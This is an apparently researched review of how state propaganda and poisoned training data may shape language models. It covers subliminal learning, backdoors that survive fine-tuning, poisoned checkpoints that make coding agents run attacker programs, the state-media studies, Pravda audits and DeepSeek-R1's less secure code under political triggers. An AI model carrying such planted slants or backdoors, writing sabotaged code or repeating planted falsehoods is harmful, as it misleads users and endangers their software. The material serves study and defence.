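Emergent misalignment would also be an awkward tool for a state, because users would soon abandon a chatbot that recommends robbing banks. It matters more as a possible accident, since a developer or an attacker who trains a model on narrow political material might change much more than intended. The security company CrowdStrike has suggested emergent misalignment as one possible reason why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive in China. The effects of narrow training don't always spread, however.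 When Yan and colleagues planted hostility to Joe Biden in a model, its answers about comparable subjects hardly changed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up traits of the teacher that the text never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers became fonder of owls, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the trait. Students also picked up misalignment this way.

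The researchers did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Let both models begin with the same weights, and let d be the change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let g be the list of derivatives that measure how the output responds to each weight. If d is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · d. One step of training to match the teacher then changes the student's weights by

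student's change = η × (g · d) × g

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d in the same entry-by-entry way:

student's change · d = η × (g · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher overall, whatever the input was about. For example, with two weights, if d = (0.3, −0.1) and g = (2, 1), then g · d is 0.5 and the student moves by η × (1.0, 0.5). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the overall movement towards the teacher is positive, at 0.25η. If the student had started from different weights, its derivatives would be different, and the square would become a product of two unrelated numbers. That product could be negative, in which case the step would move the student away from the teacher.

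This covers only one small step, and many steps on real text may behave differently. But it explains why reading the data is no defence, because the signal lies in how the numbers relate to one particular set of weights.

Because teacher and student must share a starting point, a chatbot with a secret slant couldn't pass it to all its competitors through harmless-looking text on the web, at least not in this way. But the condition is easy to meet among open-weight models, where many developers start from the same few releases. Someone could publish a slanted version of a popular model, and others could use it to write training data for their own versions of the same model. A preference for owls is very different from a judgement about a territorial dispute, so the experiment would have to be repeated with political traits before anyone could say how much of a slant survives.

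Emergent misalignment doesn't require the model that generates the training data and the model trained on it to share a starting point, although some researchers have described it as a form of subliminal learning. Vetter and colleagues used harmful answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which corrupted models from three other developers. The harm, however subtle, was in the text, so a careful reviewer could in principle find it.

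### Reused models and datasets

Students are only one kind of derived model. Zeng and colleagues point out that people who run agents on their own hardware often download a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a blend of several models instead of the original release, and somebody else has had the chance to alter each of these. Youssef and colleagues add that model-sharing sites don't verify whether an "improved" model came from the training its publisher describes.

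Later training does not always remove what an earlier owner planted in a model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which backdoored pretrained models kept the backdoor through further adaptation and carried it into new tasks. Youssef and colleagues describe a backdoor made by weight editing that also survived fine-tuning. Spin was more fragile in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, which suggests that a fixed response to a trigger is easier to pass on than a general slant, but none of these experiments compared the two in the same model.

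*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's second report of November 2026, describes how a developer who reuses a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can end up with a coding agent that runs an attacker's program. A poisoned checkpoint already contains this behaviour. Checking where the model came from wouldn't help against a poisoned dataset, because the developer starts with a sound model and unknowingly adds the behaviour by training on the data.

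Like the few-neuron attack, the Microsoft work concerns commands and not opinions. A dataset that teaches an agent to run a hostile program could also contain slanted answers about a country, as the experiments on Alpaca showed, but the Microsoft work doesn't test that.

A falsehood can spread between models without further training. Youssef and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which researchers edited false facts into some models and let them talk with unedited ones. The longer the conversations went on, the more often the unedited models took up the falsehoods. The falsehoods persisted longer when the models could look up old conversations. The researchers had also trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so the result doesn't show how far an ordinary edited model would spread its errors. Replacing the edited model will not remove a falsehood from stored conversations, where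 other models can still retrieve it.

Microsoft's main advice on altered weights is to compare every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to derive from. The comparison could reveal the few-neuron edit, which changes a few weights a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little. A slant learned from a poisoned dataset would probably look like ordinary fine-tuning, because the model learns it that way. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of AI-written software, therefore recommends that developers sign and record training data along with the weights. A signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, so a developer could still sign a model they had slanted on purpose.

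## State-produced text found in training data

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the text or altered the weights themselves. Others have searched real training data for text that governments produced. *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six linked studies. The researchers argue that governments with tight control over the news have already changed what commercial chatbots write, because developers train the chatbots on web text.

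The direct test would be to train a commercial model twice, with and without the state's text, and compare the answers. Outsiders can't do that, so each study tests one part of the argument. The researchers acknowledge that no single study is conclusive.

Five of the six studies concern China. The researchers collected state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripted or selected. The collection contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Both commercial and party newspapers ran the scripts, so a developer who excluded only official outlets would still collect many scripted articles.

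### Scripted wording in an open collection

For the first study, the researchers searched CulturaX, a public training collection built from Common Crawl, which contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. They looked for sequences of five words that also appear in the state's articles. If one document has a different sequences, another has b, and they share c, the similarity is roughly

similarity = c / √(a × b)

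A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. An article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would therefore match if they shared at least 120. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check this threshold. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

By this measure, 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or 3.1 million, matched state-coordinated media. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Most matches were not full reprints, and many were web pages that combined several items, only one of which overlapped with a state article. Only 12% of matches came from a known government or news site.

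When Waight and colleagues searched for text from Chinese-language Wikipedia in the same way as they searched for the state's, 0.13% of documents matched, about one-twelfth as many as matched the state's text. They also report a ratio of about 41 to 1, but that figure counts documents with state text by matching the text and Wikipedia documents by web address.

The first study shows that wording from state scripts is common in one public collection, especially in documents about politics. It can't determine whether a particular company trained on those documents or filtered them out. It probably also understates the state's influence, because it can't count the critical articles that censorship removed.

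### What commercial models can recite

Companies keep their training data private, so for the second study the researchers tested whether models could recite the state's text. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished the state's articles from other Chinese web text, gave models the first ten words, and compared the continuation with the real ending:

distance = characters to change, add or delete ÷ length of the longer text

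An ending counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could contain up to seven wrong characters. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as the models' rates for 1,000 phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rates fell by about half.

A model might also complete a phrase correctly because it has only one natural ending. The researchers checked this by looking up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million documents. They found only one ending for 44% of the comparison phrases but for just 6.5% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. Many of the comparison phrases that models memorised were standard notices, such as a website's disclaimer that it doesn't endorse the articles it republishes.

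A model that can reproduce a long, unpredictable passage was almost certainly trained on it. Failure to reproduce a passage is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The memorised share rises with the size of the model and the number of copies of a text in the training data.

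For the same reason, the 3% to 10% is not the share of training data that came from the Chinese state. The researchers chose the phrases a model was most likely to remember. Some were party slogans, which a model could also have learned from foreign news reports or academic writing. In a further test, models could recite some three-sentence passages chosen at random from articles that many newspapers had printed. Slogans are a less plausible explanation for that result.

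### Further training on scripted news

Neither study shows that the state's text changes a model's answers. In the third study, researchers trained copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 more documents each. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched for topic, year and length, and the last on Chinese web pages that didn't match the state's text. The researchers then trained all the copies on the same example answers, mostly in English, so that they could respond to questions.

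GPT-4o compared the further-trained models' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had not been trained on the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. This win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, and an unchanged model would score about 50%.

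Some of the changes were large. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy", while the model trained on ordinary web pages still described it as autocratic.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable on average, so part of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the strongest effect. The most useful comparison is between scripted and unscripted news, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects in the same years. However, the match was loose because the topic categories were as broad as business and finance.

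The earlier poisoning studies did not plant a political judgement in pretraining. This experiment comes close to testing that, and it shows that scripted news can cause a shift in at least one model. The researchers found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

But the conditions favoured a large effect. The extra training used only one kind of text and came at the end of pretraining, when new material has the most influence. A commercial developer would mix the same articles with far more text from other sources. The researchers also didn't use preference training, which most commercial developers use, and the effect shrank when they translated the example answers into Chinese.

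### The same question in two languages

The effect in the Llama experiment was strongest for questions in Chinese, fairly strong in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in languages such as Spanish. If the state's text has influenced commercial models, their answers should therefore be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which language each question had been asked in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

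The researchers then used language models as judges for a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. On China, the answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Correcting the judges' scores with a sample of human ratings made little difference.

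This study shows that the models' answers differ between languages, but not why. Chinese text that officials did not script may also be more favorable to China than English text is. Developers may train their models differently in each language, or a model may adjust its answer to the likely preferences of a Chinese-speaking user. The comparison also does not show which answer is more accurate.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers took 822 questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese, so the difference doesn't depend on how the researchers worded their own questions.

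The WildChat data also give some idea of how often such questions come up. The researchers estimate that 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. About 30% of those requests sought information or an opinion:

0.017 × 0.30 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5% of conversations

In nearly half of the political requests, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. A slant in those answers could reach people who never used ChatGPT. But the volunteers who contributed conversations to WildChat may not be typical users, and some contributed many.

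### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because one government's control of the media could plausibly affect most of the text in such a language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in both English and the national language, and used judge models to compare the answers.

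The less free a country's press, as measured by Reporters Without Borders, the more favourable to that country the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with the answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the two were about equally favourable or the English answers were slightly more so. The pattern also appeared with other measures of media freedom and mostly remained when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.

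This is a correlation across countries that differ in many ways besides press freedom. Some of their languages have far less text online, and a model may write less critically in a language with little training data. The researchers partly addressed this by asking about the United States and China in each language. Those answers generally didn't follow the same pattern, so a language's general tone is less likely to explain the result.

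The score is also an imperfect measure of support for a government, because the judges were asked which answer was more favourable to the country, and in most countries 18 of the questions concerned opposition politicians. Results were similar when the researchers analysed question types separately.

Waight and colleagues conclude that state control of the media is the explanation that best fits all six studies. This seems reasonable if it means that such control contributes to the slant. How much it contributes is unknown, because the only experiment that changed the training text used a small model under artificial conditions. Text may not have to be propaganda to influence models in this way. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that text from public health agencies can also influence them.

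### Repeating the tests on 2026 models

*Nature* took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by then the companies had retired most of the models tested. The researchers therefore repeated several of the tests on models available in spring 2026 and published the results on a companion website.

*Memorization Evidence* covers ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generally completed more of the state's phrases than the older models had, and still completed them more often than phrases from ordinary web text. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the researchers counted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match. They also told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. These changes matter less for the comparison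 between state phrases and ordinary ones, because each model was tested on both under the same conditions.

The difference between languages also remained. *Model Audit* reports that all nine models tested gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers. The researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those were the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones may not represent the models' behaviour well.

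The original test, which compares a model's answers in different languages, cannot detect a slant that is equal in every language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. When *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer. Odds of 40 to 1 correspond to giving the more favourable answer in about 98% of comparisons. A model trained to satisfy Chinese regulators might well be slanted equally in every language.

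The researchers also repeated the study of 37 countries, adding China as a reference point. *Cross-National Audit* reports that models still answer more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The same researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, calls the pattern for GPT-5.5 "unmistakable". The slant has therefore outlasted at least one generation of models, although repeating the tests can't show what causes it.

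### Pravda and other operations in Common Crawl

Chinese newspapers are written mainly for readers in China, but the Pravda network, the Russian-linked group of websites mentioned earlier, looks more like an attempt to reach AI systems. In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for the network's pages and for text from other Russian and Chinese operations. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 one year later.

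The site is easy to copy because its robots.txt file, which sets out where automated crawlers may go, links to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages. Even so, the number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number in the archive.

Each Common Crawl release contains about 2 billion items. If one release included all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. They could still affect what a model learns about a subject on which little else exists. DFRLab says that so much propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. The page count alone doesn't justify that much confidence.

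One reason is that each developer decides which parts of the archive to use, and filters remove most pages. Only about 5.5% passed in the test described earlier. A model may also learn little from a page it trains on.

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, for memorized text. It gave the model the opening of a known article and had it generate the rest. A base model suits this test because post-training may keep a chatbot from reproducing text it has memorized.

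| Material | What Common Crawl held | What Llama 3.1 405B reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No meaningful test possible, as most pages are too recent |
| RT article on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the whole article, nearly word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing found |
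| Ordinary pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their article text | Nothing found |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | A Chinese state broadcaster's release, nearly word for word |

The result for RT, a Russian state broadcaster, is strong evidence that the article was in Llama's training data, though Meta may have collected a copy from somewhere other than Common Crawl. The result doesn't show that the model would repeat the false claim to someone who asked about biolabs. A model that can recite an article can still answer correctly, because it has also learned from other sources.

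The two operations left little or no trace, probably for different reasons. Glassbridge's ordinary pages load their text with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. The text of Reliable Russian News reached the archive, but Meta may have filtered it out. The model may also have trained on some of those pages without memorising them, so its failure to reproduce the text is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them.

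Llama 3.1 405B can't be used to determine whether language models learned Pravda stories in training, because its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material and nearly a year before the archive began to collect the English site in bulk. The test needs a large base model with a more recent cutoff, which companies rarely release. Chatbots that cite or repeat Pravda stories aren't sufficient evidence either, because they may have found the pages through a web search.

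DFRLab nevertheless states in its introduction that training data "has already been compromised". Its results support this for the RT article and the press release, but not yet for Pravda. It also cites the 250-document result, which is weak evidence of how many news stories would change a model's answer about Ukraine.

### Whether anyone meant to influence the models

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was indirect and unintentional. The dates of the Chinese articles support this view, since the scripted ones appeared between 2012 and 2022, mostly before chatbots were widely used. The government also had an obvious reason to script them without chatbots in mind, because it wanted to influence its own citizens. In Good Authority, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but they expect governments to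 try in future if they aren't already.

DFRLab judges that the people behind Pravda "almost certainly" intend to shape certain models' answers. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi wrote in 2025 that state-backed outlets often publish mainly to infect AI models with false claims.

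These judgements concern different operations, so both could be right. Pravda's volume and its openness to crawlers fit an attempt to reach models. But a sitemap also helps a site appear in ordinary search results, and DFRLab's audit contains no internal documents or testimony about what the operators wanted. Even if they were targeting AI systems, they may have cared more about search than about training. Glassbridge's designers probably weren't thinking of training, because they used pages that a major crawler can't read.

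Whether a state intended its text to influence models is also a poor guide to whether it did. There is stronger evidence that Chinese state newspapers have changed models' answers than that Pravda has, even though the newspapers' editors were probably not thinking about AI.

A security researcher planted text in public code repositories, and it reportedly reached DeepSeek's training data. The intent is clear, but the effect is poorly documented. The only source Banerjee and Aarne cite is a post the researcher co-wrote.

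The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar claim by this researcher about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some observers called it training-data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks explained that the model had found the planted text with its search tool. The case shows how easily people confuse text a model finds by searching with text it learned in training, though it doesn't disprove the DeepSeek claim. An independent researcher could check that claim by running the DeepSeek model without web access, since DeepSeek has published its weights.

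## Tests of deployed chatbots and open-weight models

Most commercial chatbots can search the web as they answer, so it is hard to tell from their answers whether they learned propaganda in training. Qwen 2.5-Max, for example, found the planted text by searching. Researchers have nevertheless tested many chatbots for Russian and Chinese propaganda, with results ranging from a few per cent of answers to most answers. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted.

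### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites publish about 20,000 articles every two days but have few readers. One English-language site had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

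The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) argued that the network appears designed to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic it named LLM grooming. The nonprofit's definition includes "malign intent", so anyone who uses the term in this sense makes a claim about the publisher's aims as well as the volume of text.

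The network's material can also reach chatbots indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles in many languages. Pages from those sites have also entered Common Crawl, though that doesn't show that any model was trained on them.

### Two audits with very different results

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and as a malicious request for misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safety rules. The chatbots repeated the claim in 151 of the 450 answers, refuted it in 217 and did neither in 82.

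*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, October 2025) reported a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's claims, three concerned well-known claims (such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine), and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories.

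| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims in three wordings | 13, all neutral |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a falsehood | Stating it, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that did so | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers with links to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |
| Results for each chatbot | Withheld | Published |

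The two studies found Pravda links in fairly similar shares of answers, so the large difference in false answers is probably due more to how the questions were worded and the answers scored than to how often the chatbots found the network's pages. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it.

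A short calculation shows how much wording could explain. Suppose NewsGuard's 150 answers to neutral questions had been false 5% of the time. To reach the same total, the other 300 would have needed a rate of

(151 − 0.05 × 150) ÷ 300 ≈ 48%

That is plausible for questions with false premises and requests for misinformation, but chatbots also gave false answers to neutral questions. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that they had.

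Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. Under NewsGuard's rules, an answer that called the claim misinformation counted as a refutation, while one that repeated it with a weaker caveat still counted as false. NewsGuard says its three wordings reflect how people use chatbots. Some people do ask chatbots to write propaganda or ask about rumours they already believe, but it isn't clear that such requests make up two-thirds of real use.

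A query's wording affects the sources a chatbot cites as well as its answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Kremlin-attributed sources in the answers to almost a quarter of malicious queries, compared with just over 10% of neutral ones.

The lower figure also has weaknesses. The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and asking each one 32 times shows little about how the chatbots would handle other claims. The figure is also an average over four chatbots and describes none of them well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers without linking to Pravda, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda links.

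### Whether the answers came from training or search

NewsGuard first writes in its report that the network is infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but later describes how propaganda could saturate training data. Some news coverage dropped the distinction between the two, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

The audit can't support that headline. Pravda only republishes other people's material, so a chatbot that repeats a claim without citing a source could have picked it up elsewhere. Where chatbots did cite Pravda, the link shows that they found the page through a search. The timing also suggests a search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article about the effigy dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. That left almost no time for a developer to train a model on the article and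 release it.

NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject. Four days after publishing the audit, it announced a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations (NewsGuard, 2025). This is a good reason to want to see the full set of prompts and answers, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Alyukov and colleagues left web search at each chatbot's default setting, so the chatbot decided whether to search. This matches ordinary use, but they can't separate the effects of training from those of search either.

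### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think that most of the Pravda links they found are explained by data voids, which are subjects on which little reliable text exists. If no mainstream outlet has covered a claim, a chatbot that searches for it may find only the network's pages. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims linked to Pravda, compared with 14 of the 160 answers about NewsGuard's claims and 20 of the 160 about obscure ones. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links in all three groups.

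This is good evidence that the network's influence is narrow, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A model that had learned Pravda's claims in training might still answer well-known questions correctly, thanks to better sources. The operators might also be filling data voids on purpose. The researchers consider this unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it, but copying everything may be the cheapest way to fill as many voids as possible.

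They think it less likely that the chatbots were making things up, because the chatbots didn't invent web addresses and several made the same errors. In most cases the links did little to mislead, and only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. However, ten treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves.

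### Audits of newer models

A much larger audit supports the lower figure. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, even when the questions were based on propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

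The best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. Greene and Shapiro say earlier work found higher rates because it used few questions, chose them by opaque methods and did not account for the randomness of models' answers.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tells a more worrying story. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. One question was whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye in Ukraine, which GDI says had not happened. Both models repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. This includes answers that named the source or disputed the claim. The share of all answers that repeated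 a claim and presented it as true was

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

These rates are still high, but they don't contradict Greene and Shapiro's because GDI deliberately looked for the models' weak spots. A user's overall risk depends on how often real questions fall into such voids, which neither study measured. Answers were also inconsistent. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral sometimes answered that there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village and sometimes that it had.

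GDI then tested blocking the sites that poison search results, a remedy DFRLab also mentions. When GDI told Claude's search to exclude 191 sites, those sites appeared in the results for one of 34 matched answers instead of 30. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of the 34). NewsGuard had warned that blocking Pravda still leaves the outlets it copies from. The sample is too small to show whether a longer list would help.

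Demos, a British think tank, studied a different Russian operation, the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice. Its researchers chose 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles (Euronews, 2026) and collected 3,000 answers from five models. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that 16.6% of the answers served the operation's aim and that another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. One critic, in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, but considers this unsurprising.

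Audits that count citations produce higher figures. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. Such figures help show which sites chatbots promote, but an answer can cite a page without agreeing with it. Reporters Without Borders investigated whether chatbots give users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and most did, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

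### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined programming, where a political slant would be hard to notice. CrowdStrike tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so neither web search nor any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app could affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a short instruction about whom the code was for. The customer might be a hospital, a company in Taiwan or nobody in particular. They sent every combination five times:

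50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The location had no bearing on the tasks. Another language model graded the security of the code.

27.2 − 19 = 8.2 percentage points

27.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.43

The share of vulnerable code therefore rose by 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Each instruction produced only 250 answers. If these were independent and the baseline also came from 250 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be roughly 1 to 16 percentage points. With so many instructions to compare, a few differences of this size could arise by chance. The wider pattern is more convincing, because code was significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong,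 a spiritual movement banned in China.

The grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between the instructions. Grading errors could create a false difference only if the grader was more likely to mark code as vulnerable when it mentioned, say, Tibet.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then refused. Since CrowdStrike had added no filter, the refusals must come from the model's weights.

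A smaller model that DeepSeek had built by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. The bias apparently passed to Llama, probably through the content of R1's answers. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the two models started from different weights.

### Why sabotage seems unlikely

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to comply with China's content law, and that the model learned negative associations with names such as "Uyghurs". These associations may then have affected its code, as in emergent misalignment.

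The flaws also look more like accidents than sabotage. One program for a financial institution in Tibet was not valid code, which a customer would discover when trying to run it. In another test, the model built a Uyghur group a website with no working login system, so anyone could open the administrator's page. A saboteur would presumably prefer a program that works but contains one well-hidden weakness. Refusals are even less useful to a saboteur because they warn the customer that something is wrong.

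None of this proves that political training caused the flaws. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, only one on the answers China's rules require, and comparing the code they write. CrowdStrike's original result also needs independent replication, which should be feasible because DeepSeek has published the weights.

### Political answers from Chinese models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported that three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The ratio alone doesn't show how common these narratives were, since a fourfold difference could be between 1% and 4% or between 20% and 80%.

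CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Agreement was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since its September report, so the scores in the two reports aren't comparable.

The difference between Chinese and English resembles what Waight and colleagues found in American models, but the causes may differ. A Chinese developer has to satisfy a regulator that inspects its models, whereas an American developer may have collected more state-scripted text in Chinese than in English.

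CAISI has an interest in the results of its evaluations. When it released the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary presented them as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's published evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, covers capability and cost but not political content. The best evidence on that model's political content is therefore the test by Waight and colleagues described earlier.

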